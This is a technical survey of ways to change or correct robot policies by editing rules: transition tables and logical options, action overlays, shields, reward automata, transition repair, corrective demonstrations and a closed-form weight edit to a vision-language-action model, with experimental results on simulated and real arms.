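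Each option has a summary that gives the expected reward along the way and the discount for the time it takes. In the corridor, going from cell 3 to the burger takes one step and is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, while going to the sandwich takes two steps and is worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. After the edit, the burger option drops to 6.561. These values are the same as before, but the planner now compares two skills instead of calculating a value for each small movement.

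After an edit, only the meta-policy needs updating. Araki and colleagues tested this on a delivery grid, a simulated two-link arm and a simulated Panda arm that packed food into a lunchbox. The meta-policy for a new task took 10 to 50 rounds of planning and no new data from the environment, while learning the original policy had taken tens of thousands of steps. A version that learned its meta-policy by trial and error, without direct access to the automaton's transitions, needed about 50 to 250 steps. A greedy version that always chose the next stage that was easiest to reach needed no replanning, but it sometimes took a worse route overall, for example when the nearer of two packages was further from the next stop.

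Araki and colleagues proved that the new plan completes the new task under certain conditions. Every option must reach its subgoal, and the goal must be reachable from every stage through subgoals alone, without relying on outside events such as a phone call. The rewards are sufficient if the stages have positive weights, every step has a finite negative reward, and the episode ends only at the goal. On the arms, the options are neural networks that stay frozen after an edit, so the proof applies only if they still reach their subgoals from wherever the arm is when each one starts in the new order.

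The proof covers new goals and new orders. Prohibitions work differently because, in the basic version, each option trains on a reward that includes a penalty for breaking safety rules. Adding a new prohibition would therefore probably require retraining the options. The penalty is also finite, so an option could learn to break a rule if obeying it required a long enough detour.

### Other ways for a rule to change behaviour

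Several other methods let people change a robot's behaviour through readable rules, without a planner that works through the automaton. They differ in how much the system must recompute after an edit and in what the person editing can then rely on. The last column of the table below assumes that the symbols match the world.

| What the person edits | What the system recomputes | What the editor can rely on |
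|---|---|---|
| Transition table, with a planner over squares | The value of every pair of square and stage | The best plan under the new table |
| Transition table, with a planner over learned skills | The choice of skill | Completion of the new task, if every skill reaches its subgoal |
| Logic program or decision tree that is the policy | Nothing | The new action wherever the edited rule applies |
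| Overlay on a policy's action probabilities | The probabilities at each step | A shift towards or away from the named actions |
| Hard constraint with a shield | The permitted actions, and sometimes the shield itself | No forbidden actions, once a valid shield is in force |
| Automaton that supplies the reward | The policy, through further training | Nothing before training |

### Rules that choose actions directly

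A decision tree runs a series of tests on the robot's observations, and the robot takes the action at the end of the branch. The logic programs that Baugh and colleagues extracted from their networks also map observations directly to actions. An edit to either kind of policy takes effect the next time the edited rule applies, with no planning or training.

The editor then has to work out which actions must change, which a planner would otherwise do. In the corridor, a direct policy might contain the rule "in cell 3, go right", and reversing that rule is enough. In a ten-cell corridor with the same items at the two ends, the rules for cells 6 to 9 all send the robot to the burger, so the editor would have to find and reverse all four. With a better vocabulary, the policy could contain the single rule "go to the nearer item", and one change would fix the whole corridor, but only because someone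 had already built a reliable way to find and approach an item.

Araki and colleagues described differentiable decision trees, whose branching rules are learned by gradient descent, as interpretable but not easy to manipulate. They did not compare editing such a tree with editing an automaton. The difficulty probably depends on the edit. Adding the rule "Never press this button while the door is open" may take one new branch near the top of a tree. Adding "Pack the banana first" is harder, because a tree whose only input is the current situation may have no record of what the robot has packed.

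### Rules laid over a trained policy

A person can also adjust a policy's output without changing the policy itself. In *Interactive Policy Shaping for Human-Robot Collaboration with Transparent Matrix Overlays* (2023), a user gives verbal commands that become if-then rules, and the rules change the probabilities of the robot's actions while it works. In tests, both in simulation and on a physical robot, the robot helped a person make breakfast.

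A prohibitory overlay lowers the probability of actions that match a rule, and a permissive overlay raises it. A transfer overlay moves probability from one action to another, for example from doing a job to talking the user through it. Several overlays can apply at once. Because they are separate from the policy, a user can see which rules are active.

Suppose a policy picks up a burger with probability 0.6, picks up a sandwich with probability 0.3 and waits with probability 0.1. Completely suppressing the burger and rescaling raises the probability of picking up the sandwich to 0.75 and of waiting to 0.25. The robot now waits two and a half times as often, which the user didn't request. A transfer overlay from burger to sandwich would raise the sandwich's probability to 0.9 and leave waiting at 0.1, which is probably closer to what the user wanted.

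An overlay adjusts one decision at a time, so it can leave a robot without a workable plan. For example, suppose a corridor has six cells, with the sandwich in cell 1, the burger in cell 6 and the robot in cell 5. The original policy goes to the nearer item, and a new rule blocks entry to cell 6. In cell 5, the robot can only move left. In cell 4, the burger is still nearer than the sandwich, so the old policy sends the robot right again. The robot obeys the rule but moves back and forth between the two cells and never eats. Logical value iteration would send it straight to the sandwich, because an edit to the table also changes the values in cells 4 and 5.

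### Editable constraints and shields

A shield is a filter that blocks forbidden actions at the moment the policy chooses them. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) computed shields automatically from temporal-logic rules. They proposed placing the shield either before the decision, where it gives the agent a list of safe actions, or after it, where it replaces the chosen action if that action would break a rule.

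Khandelwal, Yip and Sheth (2026), in *Toward Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning via Editable Specifications*, proposed making the rules behind a shield the main way to adapt an agent. The rules would sit in a knowledge graph, a database of facts and relations that a person can edit. The graph G contains hard constraints, preferences and applicability rules, which describe when an action makes sense. If C(s, a, G) = 1 means that action a is forbidden in state s, the permitted actions are

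A_G(s) = {a ∈ A | C(s, a, G) = 0}

and the agent chooses among them in proportion to the original policy's probabilities:

π̃(a | s, G) ∝ π(a | s, G) · 1[a ∈ A_G(s)]

The last factor is 1 for a permitted action and 0 for a forbidden one. If a factory starts requiring a supervisor's approval for a tool, someone adds the constraint, and the tool is no longer permitted from the next step. The policy's weights stay the same, and the graph records the change.

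Khandelwal and colleagues distinguish edits within the graph's existing schema from edits that extend it. The schema is the graph's vocabulary, including its object types and the actions it can refer to. Changing a constraint or preference within that vocabulary needs little or no training, but adding a new skill, object type or observable feature may need some. The same limit applies to apples in the lunchbox table.

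The proposal offers less for preferences than for constraints. A preference, such as using less energy when there is time to spare, reduces the reward for certain actions:

r_G(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · c_P(s, a, G)

Here c_P is the penalty for violating the preference and λ sets its importance. Editing the preference changes this formula immediately, but a trained policy doesn't calculate its reward before acting, so its behaviour stays the same until it has trained on the new reward. Khandelwal and colleagues suggest a quicker method that uses preferences to reweight the permitted actions directly, and they allow for limited fine-tuning. They also accept that a policy may perform poorly after a constraint removes many of its usual actions, as in the six-cell corridor.

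Khandelwal and colleagues' position paper has no experiments. They say their guarantees require reliable grounding, where grounding is the link between a symbol and what the robot senses. If the database doesn't list a glass as fragile, a rule about fragile objects won't protect it.

### Why a new constraint may not work at once

The formula for permitted actions applies to each action separately. That is enough for a rule like "do not use this tool", but many safety rules require looking further ahead. If a cart needs two cells to stop, a filter that forbids only the move into a dangerous cell acts when the cart is one cell away, which is too late. A proper shield has to brake the cart earlier, while a safe sequence of actions still exists.

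*Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) describes such a shield. Before the robot starts, an algorithm finds every state from which the robot can stay safe forever, whatever disturbances occur, and every action that keeps it among those states. During operation, the shield allows these actions and replaces any others. The policy can be a black box, because the calculation needs only a model of how the robot moves.

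If the safety rule changes, a system with a conventional shield has to compute a new one from scratch. Preparing a shield for every combination of rules is rarely practical, since 20 possible rules have more than a million combinations. Corsi and colleagues instead compute one shield per rule in advance and combine the relevant ones when needed. An action is permitted if all of those shields permit it. In some states, one shield may allow only a left turn and another only a right turn, which leaves no permitted action. The algorithm removes such a state from the safe set, then removes any action that could lead there, and repeats until every remaining state has a safe action.

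Corsi and colleagues tested this on a robot navigating unknown territory, where each newly discovered obstacle changes the safety rule. Preparing the shields took a few minutes. Updating them took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step on average, and computing a new shield each time was up to five times slower. The robot stayed safe in every run, which they call unsurprising because the method guarantees it mathematically. The rule changes came from the robot's sensors. A human edit would require the same update, which would be this fast only if the new rule was on the list prepared in advance.

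A few seconds can matter to a moving robot, but a faster computer would solve only part of the problem. When a new rule arrives, the robot may already be in a state where no action can satisfy it, such as inside an area that has just become forbidden. Corsi and colleagues call this the safe handover problem. For navigation, they treat everything beyond the sensors' range as unsafe, so that the robot always has a way to stay in the area it can see. The robot keeps using its current shield until it finds a new one that covers its present state. This works for obstacles that don't move, but it makes the robot drive very cautiously. It doesn't guarantee a safe handover when a person suddenly bans an area the robot had good reason to consider safe.

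### Automata that supply the reward

In the remaining approach, the automaton affects the robot mainly through training. In *Automata Guided Reinforcement Learning With Demonstrations*, Li, Ma and Belta (2018) trained an arm of a Baxter robot to visit red, green and blue disks. Software converted a temporal-logic formula describing the task into an automaton, which generated the reward.

The reward measures how close the arm is to leaving the current stage. The gripper counts as having reached a disk when it is within 5 centimetres. In the first stage of the red-green-blue task, the reward is 5 centimetres minus the distance to the red disk, so it is −15 at a distance of 20 centimetres and +2 at a distance of 3. Once the gripper reaches the red disk, the automaton moves to the next stage and the reward depends on the distance to the green disk. If the task allows the gripper to go to any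 of several disks next, the reward uses the distance to the nearest one. Nobody has to design a reward by hand, which becomes difficult in tasks with many steps.

The policy is a neural network that receives the joint angles, the positions of the disks and the current stage. Suppose someone edits the automaton so that green comes before red. The reward formula changes immediately, but the network's weights don't, and it has learned to go to red in the starting stage. The arm would probably go to red and stay near it, because the automaton cannot leave the starting stage until the gripper reaches green. The corridor robot with an outdated plan had the same problem, but it only needed to replan, whereas this arm needs more training. For their two tasks, Li and colleagues trained separate policies, one to visit the disks in a fixed order and one to visit them in any order, with 50 human demonstrations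 for each.

Some of what the network has learned may be reusable. Li and colleagues point out that holding the stage input fixed produces a meaningful behaviour on its own, such as going to the red disk, and that these behaviours could be combined. In the options paper, Araki and colleagues objected that when a method learns one behaviour per stage, each behaviour fits a specific path through the automaton, so it is not guaranteed to work after someone changes the path.

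Fitting a specific path can also be an advantage. Araki and colleagues compared their options with reward machines, a similar method in which an automaton supplies the reward and the robot learns one behaviour per stage. On the simulated arms, reward machines needed about ten times as many training steps but eventually earned more reward. Araki and colleagues suggest this is because a policy trained on the whole task can learn to swing through one subgoal on the way to the next, while separately trained options can't take into account what comes afterwards.

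## Correcting a learned mistake by editing

The planner works from the transition table, so a person who finds a mistake in the table can try to fix it by editing the table. In a 2021 article, Araki and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated car that ran some red lights.

### The red-light experiment

Araki and colleagues imagined that some drivers in a set of demonstrations had broken the rules. They represented this with a driving table that was wrong only in its probabilities for a car that reaches a red light during the initial stage of ordinary driving.

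| Next stage | Faulty table | Corrected table |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 0.1 | 0 |
| Left lane | 0 | 0 |
| Red light | 0.9 | 1 |
| Goal | 0 | 0 |
| Trap | 0 | 0 |

The correction moves 0.1 from the "initial" entry to the "red light" entry. Araki and colleagues simulated 1,000 drives with each table. The car ran 9.88% of red lights with the faulty table and none with the corrected one.

The first figure follows from the table. When the car reaches a red light, the simulation draws the next stage from the column of probabilities. Nine times in ten, the car enters the red-light stage, where the best action is to wait because only a green light leads out of that stage. One time in ten, the car stays in the initial stage, where the best action is to keep driving. It drives on at once, so there is only one draw per light, and the car should run about 10% of lights. With one light per drive, chance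 would typically move the result by about one percentage point, so 9.88% is well within the expected range.

The second figure follows just as directly, because the corrected table always puts the car in the red-light stage. The experiment therefore confirms that the planner acts according to the table. It is much weaker evidence that editing can correct mistakes a robot has actually learned, because Araki and colleagues constructed the fault and made the edit themselves. Their caption describes the faulty rule as learned, but the article reports no training on rule-breaking drivers.

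The table the algorithm learned from law-abiding drivers also had no separate red-light stage to receive the missing 0.1. Real bad driving could be harder to correct. Some drivers might run red lights only at empty junctions, but a table without a proposition for empty junctions would group them with drivers who run red lights anywhere.

### The steps of a correction

Every correction requires someone to notice a fault, locate it in the model, change the model and check for side effects. Araki and colleagues could skip the first two steps because they had introduced the fault themselves. They checked only how the car behaved at red lights, and did not report whether the corrected car still reached its goal and kept to the right lane as often as before.

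Other methods automate more of this work. The last row of the table describes a method for policies that have no symbolic model.

| Method | Who notices the fault | Who locates it | Who makes the change | How to check for side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct edit to a table or logic program | A person | A person, by reading the rules | A person | Reread the rules and test the robot |
| Transition repair | A person, by watching a recording | A person marks the moment, and a solver finds the parameters | The solver | Test the robot in new situations |
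| Corrective demonstration | A person, when the robot fails | A learning algorithm | The learning algorithm | Inspect the new automaton and test the robot |
| Closed-form weight edit | A person or an automatic test | A researcher or an AI system, by replaying decisions | A formula | Run the old and new policies from the same starting points |

### Editing a logic program and returning it to the network

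The logic programs that Baugh and colleagues extract from Neural DNF-MT choose actions directly, so a person can correct a mistake by editing the rule that produces the wrong action. They can then translate the edited program back into the network without a solver or more training.

The reverse translation is simple because each rounded weight stands for one condition. A weight of 6 means the condition must be true, −6 means it must be false, and 0 means it doesn't matter. Suppose the rule is that an agent goes forward if the path is clear, the door is open and the light is on. The node for this rule has three weights of 6 and a bias of 6 − 18 = −12.

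Now the editor decides that the light is irrelevant and deletes that condition. Its weight becomes 0 and the bias becomes 6 − 12 = −6. When the other two conditions are true, the total is 12 − 6 = 6, so the rule works as intended. With the old bias of −12, the total could never rise above 0 and the agent would never go forward. The model prevents this mistake by calculating the bias from the weights.

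Baugh and colleagues say they translate the program back into a network because the network can run quickly in many copies of an environment at once. This should also make it faster to test an edit in many situations. They describe this reverse translation only for deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in the same situation, so it does not cover programs with action probabilities, such as the one for blackjack.

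A deterministic program must choose exactly one action in every situation, and an edit can easily break this requirement. If someone adds the rule "stop if the alarm is on", the program selects both "stop" and "go forward" when the path is clear, the door is open and the alarm is on. The editor must also add "and the alarm is off" to the rule for going forward, and to every other rule that could apply during an alarm.

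When the extraction procedure simplifies a deterministic policy, it guards against mistakes by removing a connection only if the agent still follows the same path. That safeguard doesn't work for corrections, because they are meant to change the path, so the editor has to work out which changes are intended and which are side effects.

### Marking the state the robot should have entered

Sometimes a robot performs its steps in the right order but switches between them at the wrong moment. *Interactive Robot Transition Repair With SMT* (Holtz, Guha and Biswas, 2018) presents SRTR, a method for correcting this kind of fault. The symbolic models it corrects are state machines written by engineers rather than learned. Each state runs a controller, and numerical parameters determine when the robot moves to another state.

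The user watches a recording of the robot, finds a moment when it was in the wrong state and marks the state it should have been in. In *Demo* (Holtz, Guha and Biswas, 2018), the user does this in a log viewer that replays a simulated soccer match next to a log of the robot's internal state. The user picks the correct state from a drop-down menu and doesn't need to know which parameter is wrong.

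One example is a soccer robot that approached a ball but didn't kick it. To move from the "go to ball" state to the "kick" state, the robot has to meet four conditions:

- Its aiming error must be smaller than a set margin.
- The ball's distance, here 50, must be less than the parameter maxDist, here 80.
- The ball's sideways offset, here 40, must be less than maxDist × sin(viewAng), where viewAng is a viewing angle of 30 degrees. This product is 80 × 0.5 = 40.
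- Enough time must have passed since the last kick.

The third condition fails because 40 is not less than 40. After the user marks "kick", the algorithm replaces every sensor reading in the program with its recorded value, so only the parameters remain unknown. The third condition becomes 40 < (80 + δ) × 0.5, where δ is the change to maxDist. Any positive δ satisfies it, and in the published example the solver raises maxDist to 80.5.

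With several corrections, the solver looks for the parameter changes that minimise

Σ wᵢ + Σ |δⱼ|

where δⱼ is the change to parameter j. The penalty wᵢ is 0 if the new parameters satisfy correction i and a fixed number H if they don't. In the example, H is 1, so it is cheaper to change maxDist by 0.5 than to ignore the correction. A high H makes the solver satisfy more corrections through larger changes. The penalty also lets it find a compromise when the user's corrections contradict one another.

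Even this small repair has a side effect. Because maxDist also appears in the second condition, the robot can now kick balls slightly further away. Widening the viewing angle would have avoided this, but the solver can't handle a parameter inside a sine function, so it keeps viewAng fixed.

Holtz and colleagues compared SRTR with an expert who had 30 minutes to adjust the parameters by hand, with access to the full program and a simulator. The first three tasks in the table come from the 2018 paper. *SMT-based Robot Transition Repair* (Holtz, Guha and Biswas, 2020) added the fourth, in which a car must overtake slower traffic without getting too close to another vehicle.

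| Task | Parameters | Corrections | Success before | Success after expert's changes | Success after SRTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soccer: score a goal | 12 | 2 | 42% | 44% | 89% |
| Soccer: deflect a pass | 5 | 3 | 1% | 65% | 80% |
| Dock with a charging station | 9 | 3 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Overtake slower cars | 5 | 2 | 50.4% | 71.4% | 86.1% |

Each test used thousands of simulated situations, so the repairs worked beyond the few moments the user had marked. In a separate test on the goal-scoring robot, an exhaustive search over six parameters reached the same 89% as SRTR, but took 1,300 hours of computing time compared with SRTR's 10 milliseconds.

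The number of corrections needed depends heavily on which ones are chosen. Two deliberately chosen corrections were enough for 89% success on the scoring task. When Holtz and colleagues drew corrections at random from 40 simulated situations, average success peaked at 87% with 23 corrections. A user who is worse at picking informative mistakes may need many more corrections than the table lists.

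SRTR also worked on a real soccer robot, over 90 trials per version. With parameters from the simulator, the robot succeeded in about a quarter of trials. Three corrections raised this to 73%, and two more to about 85%. The group's competition robot, which has extra states for situations that did not occur in these trials, succeeded in about 75%.

The opposite fault, kicking too early, is harder to repair. The user can mark that moment as "not kick", but in the 2020 experiments this raised success only from 78.5% to 78.6%, probably because the smallest change that prevents a kick at one instant may still allow it an instant later. Holtz and colleagues therefore added a "continue" correction, which simulates the next moments with the robot staying in its current state. In their test, one such correction produced 26 constraints against kicking and one in favour of it at the right time.

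Another version of the repair added 20 constraints from situations that the robot already handled well. The solver then accounts for side effects during the repair, because breaking good behaviour incurs a penalty. "Continue" corrections combined with these constraints gave substantially better success rates than the single "not kick" mark.

SRTR assumes that the state machine has the right states and connections and that each controller works. In the lunchbox task, it could adjust how close the hand must be to the banana before "the robot has grasped the banana" counts as true, but it could not reorder the task so that the banana comes before the sandwich.

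### Adding a missing step by demonstration

If the automaton lacks a step, the user can show the robot what to do. The algorithm of Gutierrez and colleagues uses a few corrective demonstrations to determine how to change an existing automaton's structure. Each node in their automaton is a movement, with learned rules for when it can start and when it should end.

The algorithm considers three kinds of change: modifying existing nodes, adding nodes and adding edges (the connections between nodes). It tries every combination of these, with up to K new nodes. There are two options for modifying nodes, two for adding edges and K + 1 for the number of new nodes. Leaving out the combination that changes nothing gives 4K + 3 candidates. For each candidate, the algorithm retrains the model on the old and new demonstrations together. It then compares the candidates with the Akaike information criterion:

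AIC = 2k − 2 ln(L)

Here L is the likelihood of the corrective demonstrations under the candidate model and k is the number of parameters. The method selects the model with the lowest score, so a model with an extra node must fit the demonstrations much better to justify the added parameters.

Gutierrez and colleagues first tested only this selection step, on simulated block sorting. One model could sort blue blocks only if someone put them in the gripper. After a demonstration with a blue block on the table, the algorithm could connect the existing grasping node to the blue-sorting node or create a second grasping node. It chose the connection because it had the lower score (−772, versus −380 for the new node). The algorithm also made sensible choices in tests of the other two kinds of change, but the researchers had built the candidate models beforehand.

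The full algorithm performed much worse on a real robot. The robot had learned to pour from an open pitcher and now had to learn to take the lid off first. Gutierrez and colleagues recorded five demonstrations with a closed lid and cut off the beginning of each to make five open-lid demonstrations. They created 25 test cases, each with a different combination of four closed-lid and four open-lid demonstrations.

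The algorithm added nodes in all 25 cases, which was the right kind of change, but the new automaton was correct in only four. In nine, the only error was one unwanted sequence. In the other twelve, the automaton contained loops because the algorithm had confused or repeated movements. A person might be able to repair the nine by deleting the extra sequence, although Gutierrez and colleagues did not test this.

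All four correct results came from the five cases where the open-lid and closed-lid sets used the same original recordings. When even one recording differed, the algorithm never got the whole structure right, because it tended to treat small differences in movement as new steps. This is a serious problem for the method, since a real user would never repeat an earlier demonstration exactly. The scores also measure only the automaton's structure, not whether the robot could pour.

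These results are hard to compare with the table-assembly corrections of Niekum and colleagues, who measured completed assemblies. Both algorithms must reprocess all the demonstrations after each correction.

To speed this up, *Towards Online Learning from Corrective Demonstrations* (Gutierrez, Niekum and colleagues, 2018) proposed an algorithm that updates only a small part of the automaton. The user gives a partial demonstration around where the robot failed. The algorithm splits it into segments and, for each one, considers only the nodes that could start in the current situation. If a segment matches one of them, the algorithm retrains that node. Otherwise, it adds a new node and connects it to the previous one. The paper proposes a user study comparing this with teaching the task from scratch, but reports no results.

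### Correcting a policy without a symbolic model

A vision-language-action model has no table or automaton to correct. In *Distilling Instructions into Weights*, Abbas and Seraj (2026) tried to correct a fault in one such model, π₀.₅, by calculating a change to its weights from a formula instead of training it further. They worked entirely in simulation, but the model already had the fault. When the instruction was to "put the cube then the banana in the bowl", the arm picked up the cube and let go of it before reaching the bowl.

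To locate the fault, Abbas and Seraj replayed 21 recorded decisions in which the model released the cube too early, changing only the instruction and keeping the camera images and the arm's position the same. Using another name for the cube made no difference. When they placed "in the bowl" directly after the cube's name, only one to three of the early releases remained. They concluded that the model linked the bowl to the banana instead of the cube.

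Their correction makes the model process the original instruction the way it processes the clearer one. They changed 17 layers in the part of the network that reads the instruction. For each layer, a matrix K records internal signals under the original wording, and a matrix V records how the clearer wording would change the layer's output. The change to the layer's weights is

ΔW = Kᵀ(KKᵀ + λI)⁻¹V

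where I is the identity matrix and λ is a small number that limits the size of the change. This makes KΔW approximately equal to V, so the original wording now produces roughly the output that the clearer wording would have produced.

The edit raised successes from 27 to 106 on 128 starting positions that Abbas and Seraj had not used to develop it. A random change of the same size did not help. On the first 64 of these positions, the edited model succeeded 50 times with the original instruction, while the unedited model succeeded 57 times with the clearer one. A user who can retype the instruction therefore does not need this edit.

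Abbas and Seraj knew a wording that worked before they calculated the change. To test whether an AI could find a correction without their help, they gave seven separate copies of Claude Opus, a language model made by Anthropic, one faulty task each. Each copy could inspect and change the robot model's weights and run 96 practice episodes, but it couldn't train the robot model. It could test up to two edits and then had to submit one of them or leave the robot model unchanged.

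One of the seven copies succeeded. On the cube-and-banana task, it also traced the problem to the wording, then changed 1,024 values that control the gripper. Successes rose from 11 to 27 out of 64, as 22 failures became successes and 6 successes became failures. Two other copies submitted edits whose effects could have been due to chance, and four left the model unchanged.

Chance has a large effect in these tests. When Abbas and Seraj ran an unchanged model twice from the same starting positions, about a third of the outcomes differed. They estimate that a test with 64 pairs of runs can reliably detect only differences of about 19 percentage points or more. With one of the uncertain edits, successes at picking up eyeglasses rose from 18 to 27 out of 64, or 14 points, so the edit may have helped even though it didn't pass the test.

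One success in seven is therefore a poor estimate of how often weight edits work. Abbas and Seraj also cite a report by Guo and Xie that changing four parameters raised successes on another π₀.₅ task from 28 to 82 out of 92. Abbas and Seraj did not reproduce this result, and the model had already had extra training on the task.

The result also cannot show that symbolic edits are more reliable. Several of the seven faults had little to do with the rules of the task. For example, the arm could not pick up a flat box because the box's long side was wider than the gripper's opening at its usual angle. Changing a transition table wouldn't turn the wrist either. In later work on a stacking task, an edit reduced the number of times the gripper closed on empty air from 73 to 5, but success barely changed because the arm still couldn't place the third cube accurately. Neither Abbas and Seraj nor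 Araki and colleagues tried both kinds of edit on the same fault.

The result of the red-light edit was easier to predict than that of the main edit to π₀.₅. Anyone who can read the red-light table can work out that the share of lights the car runs should fall from about 10% to zero. The main edit to π₀.₅ changed 13.4% of the model's stored values and had unexpected effects on other tasks. Successes at picking up eyeglasses rose from 22 to 44 out of 64, and successes at putting a cube to the left of a bowl rose from 8 to 36. Putting the cube to the right of the bowl still never worked. Abbas and Seraj found no detectable harm on the tasks that did not improve, but recommend broad checks before using such an edit on a deployed robot.

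Their edit still passed a harder test than the red-light correction did. It removed a fault that nobody had planted, and they compared it with a random edit, tried it on new starting positions and checked for side effects on 15 other tasks. A comparable test of a symbolic correction would use demonstrations from people who really break the rules, and someone who didn't know the fault would have to find it in the learned table.

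## Transferring to a new task by editing

Araki and colleagues (2021) tested transfer by editing on a real robot arm, using three edited versions of the lunchbox task and one of the cabinet task.

### The trials on a real arm

The robot was a Jaco, a six-jointed arm with a three-fingered hand, mounted on a mobile base. A motion-capture system tracked the hand and the objects, and software converted their positions into squares on a two-dimensional grid. The planner computed a path over this grid from a table learned entirely from simulated demonstrations. Standard motion-planning software moved the joints, and a pre-programmed behaviour did the grasping. The robot therefore didn't need to recognise a sandwich or work out how to hold one. The trials tested whether an edited table would take a physical arm through the right steps when tracking, joint control and grasping already worked.

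The original lunchbox table accepts a sandwich or a burger first, followed by a banana. One edit allowed only the sandwich as the first item, another allowed only the burger, and a third put the banana first and the sandwich or burger second. These are the entries that changed, with the results of 20 runs per version:

| Stage and item picked up | Original | Sandwich only | Burger only | Banana first |
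|---|---|---|---|---|
| S0, sandwich | S1 | S1 | **S0** | **S0** |
| S0, burger | S1 | **S0** | S1 | **S0** |
| S0, banana | S0 | S0 | S0 | **S1** |
| S2, sandwich | S2 | S2 | S2 | **S3** |
| S2, burger | S2 | S2 | S2 | **S3** |
| S2, banana | S3 | S3 | S3 | **S2** |
| Redirected entries | – | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Successful runs | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

In the cabinet task, the original table succeeded in 20 of 20 runs and the edited one in 17 of 20. Araki and colleagues attribute all the failures to mechanical problems with the arm, such as dropping an object or losing grip of the cabinet key. If they are right, the planner chose suitable steps in all 120 runs.

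They gave no confidence intervals. For 17 successes in 20 runs, the 95% interval is about 64% to 95% (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples), and even 20 out of 20 is compatible with a true success rate as low as 84%. The trials therefore show that the edits work on a real arm, but not how reliably.

The edited tasks succeeded in 75 of 80 runs, and the original tasks succeeded in all 40. If the five failures had fallen at random across the 120 runs, all five would have been in edited tasks about 13% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that editing made the arm less reliable. Editing could plausibly have that effect, because a correct rule can still be harder for the gripper to carry out. In the edited cabinet task, for example, the robot fetches the key before it checks the cabinet, so the hand has to hold the key during the check.

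### How large an edit has to be

Allowing only the sandwich requires redirecting one entry. Moving the banana to the front requires redirecting six, because the table has to stop accepting the old items in S0 and start accepting them in S2. The stages for dropping an item into the box stay the same, since the robot drops whatever it is holding.

If an editor changes S0 but forgets to change S2, the robot packs the banana and then reaches S2. Only a banana advances the task there, so the planner sends the arm back to the banana's square. The quick check for an impossible task would miss this mistake because the table still has a path from start to goal. The editor would have to follow the whole path and check what ends up in the box.

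The cabinet edit is harder to get right, although the change in behaviour is just as easy to describe. Originally, the robot checks whether the cabinet is locked and fetches the key only if it needs to. Someone who already knows that the cabinet is locked may want the robot to fetch the key first. Araki and colleagues made coordinated changes in three stages:

| Stage | Event | Result after the edit | Purpose |
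|---|---|---|---|
| S0 | Checks cabinet | Trap | Stops the robot from checking first |
| S0 | Gets key | S2 | Makes fetching the key the first step |
| S2 | Checks cabinet | S4 | Makes checking the second step |
| S2 | Gets key | No longer advances the task | Removes the old second step |
| S4 | Gets key | Trap | Sends the robot on to unlock the cabinet |

The edit also changes what the stages mean. Before the edit, S2 meant that the cabinet was locked and the robot needed the key. After the edit, the robot enters S2 with the key in its hand and still has to check the cabinet. If someone had labelled S2 "needs key", the label would now be wrong, and the next editor might rely on it.

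Two of the changes could cause trouble outside the trials. The edited route, as Araki and colleagues describe it, goes straight from checking the cabinet to unlocking it, with no branch for a cabinet that is already unlocked. Because getting the key in S4 leads to the trap, a robot that drops the key at that point cannot pick it up again without failing the task. The milder lunchbox edits sent unwanted items back to the same stage, which would probably have been enough to set the order here too.

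The size of an edit depends on how the table divides the task. Adding a restriction often changes only one entry, because it blocks only one way of making progress. Changing the order of steps affects every stage whose next step is different. If the learned table contains an accidental sequence, as in the dungeon task, even a change that should only require adding one permission requires reconnecting several stages.

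### Which new tasks an edit can reach

Araki and colleagues claim that editing lets a robot generalise to "new, similar tasks". The machinery gives "similar" a fairly exact meaning. An edit can reach a task if an automaton over the existing propositions describes it, and if the robot already has a behaviour for making each required proposition true. Within those limits, an editor can do four things:

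- Restrict a step, for example by accepting only the sandwich.
- Reorder steps, for example by putting the banana first.
- Remove a step. If the first drop into the box leads from S1 to the goal, the robot skips the banana.
- Recombine steps into a longer task, such as packing the sandwich, the banana and then the burger.

The last of these needs two extra stages in the automaton as well as redirected entries, because the robot has to remember a third pickup and a third drop. The full table grows from 216 numbers to 384, but the new task still needs no new propositions, demonstrations or grasps.

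The tasks an editor can specify depend on which differences the propositions capture. If two histories produce the same propositions in the same order, any table without random transitions ends in the same stage after both. An editor therefore can't specify the ripe banana when the only available proposition is "the robot has picked up the banana". The robot could already grasp a ripe banana, so this task needs a new symbol and a way to detect ripeness, but no new motion.

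Slicing the sandwich is different because it needs a new motion, which someone has to program or train. A new category of object, like the apple in the earlier lunchbox example, can need both a new symbol and a new motion.

### Giving the robot a new formula

Instead of editing a table, a person can write the new task in temporal logic and let software build the automaton. For the lunchbox, putting the banana first means swapping two parts of the formula:

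♦(c ∧ ♦(d ∧ ♦((a ∨ b) ∧ ♦d))) ∧ □¬o

The software then produces all six changed entries, so the editor cannot forget S2. Logical value iteration could plan with the resulting table just as it does with a learned or edited one. But the person has to state the whole task, whereas someone who edits a learned table starts from what the demonstrators did and changes only what should differ.

Three methods carry out a new formula using behaviour the robot has already learned: *LTL-Transfer* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2022), *DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) and the Logical Options Framework, which plans with whole skills.

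| Method | What it reuses | Results on new tasks | When it needs more training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited table on the Jaco arm | The learned table and pre-programmed grasps | 75 of 80 runs, over four edited tasks | For new motions |
| Logical Options Framework | One skill per subgoal | Best or nearly best reward among its skills after 10 to 50 rounds of planning | For new subgoals and changed prohibitions |
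| LTL-Transfer | Skills taken from policies for 50 earlier formulas | Over 90% of 500 formulas, with no broken safety constraints | When no skill is safe to use for a required step |
| DeepLTL | One network trained on random short tasks | 86% to 100% on each of 16 complex formulas | For new propositions or a new environment |

These figures cannot be ranked against each other, because the Jaco result comes from a physical arm and the others from simulation, and the tasks have little in common. Araki and colleagues also measured the Logical Options Framework by reward rather than success rate, reasoning that a robot can earn the maximum reward only by completing the task.

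### Reusing one skill per subgoal

In the Logical Options Framework, skills are trained independently of the task, so the same skills can serve any order of subgoals. Araki and colleagues trained one set of skills in each environment and used it to plan four tasks. The first was a fixed sequence of deliveries, the second offered a choice between two packages, and the third was to deliver package c and then package a, unless someone cancels a. The fourth combined all of these features. Editing the formula can therefore add a branch that depends on an event outside the robot's control, as long as a proposition for that event exists.

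Adding a new prohibition still requires retraining the skills. The forbidden condition can hold in many places, so avoiding it may change the best route to every subgoal from every starting point.

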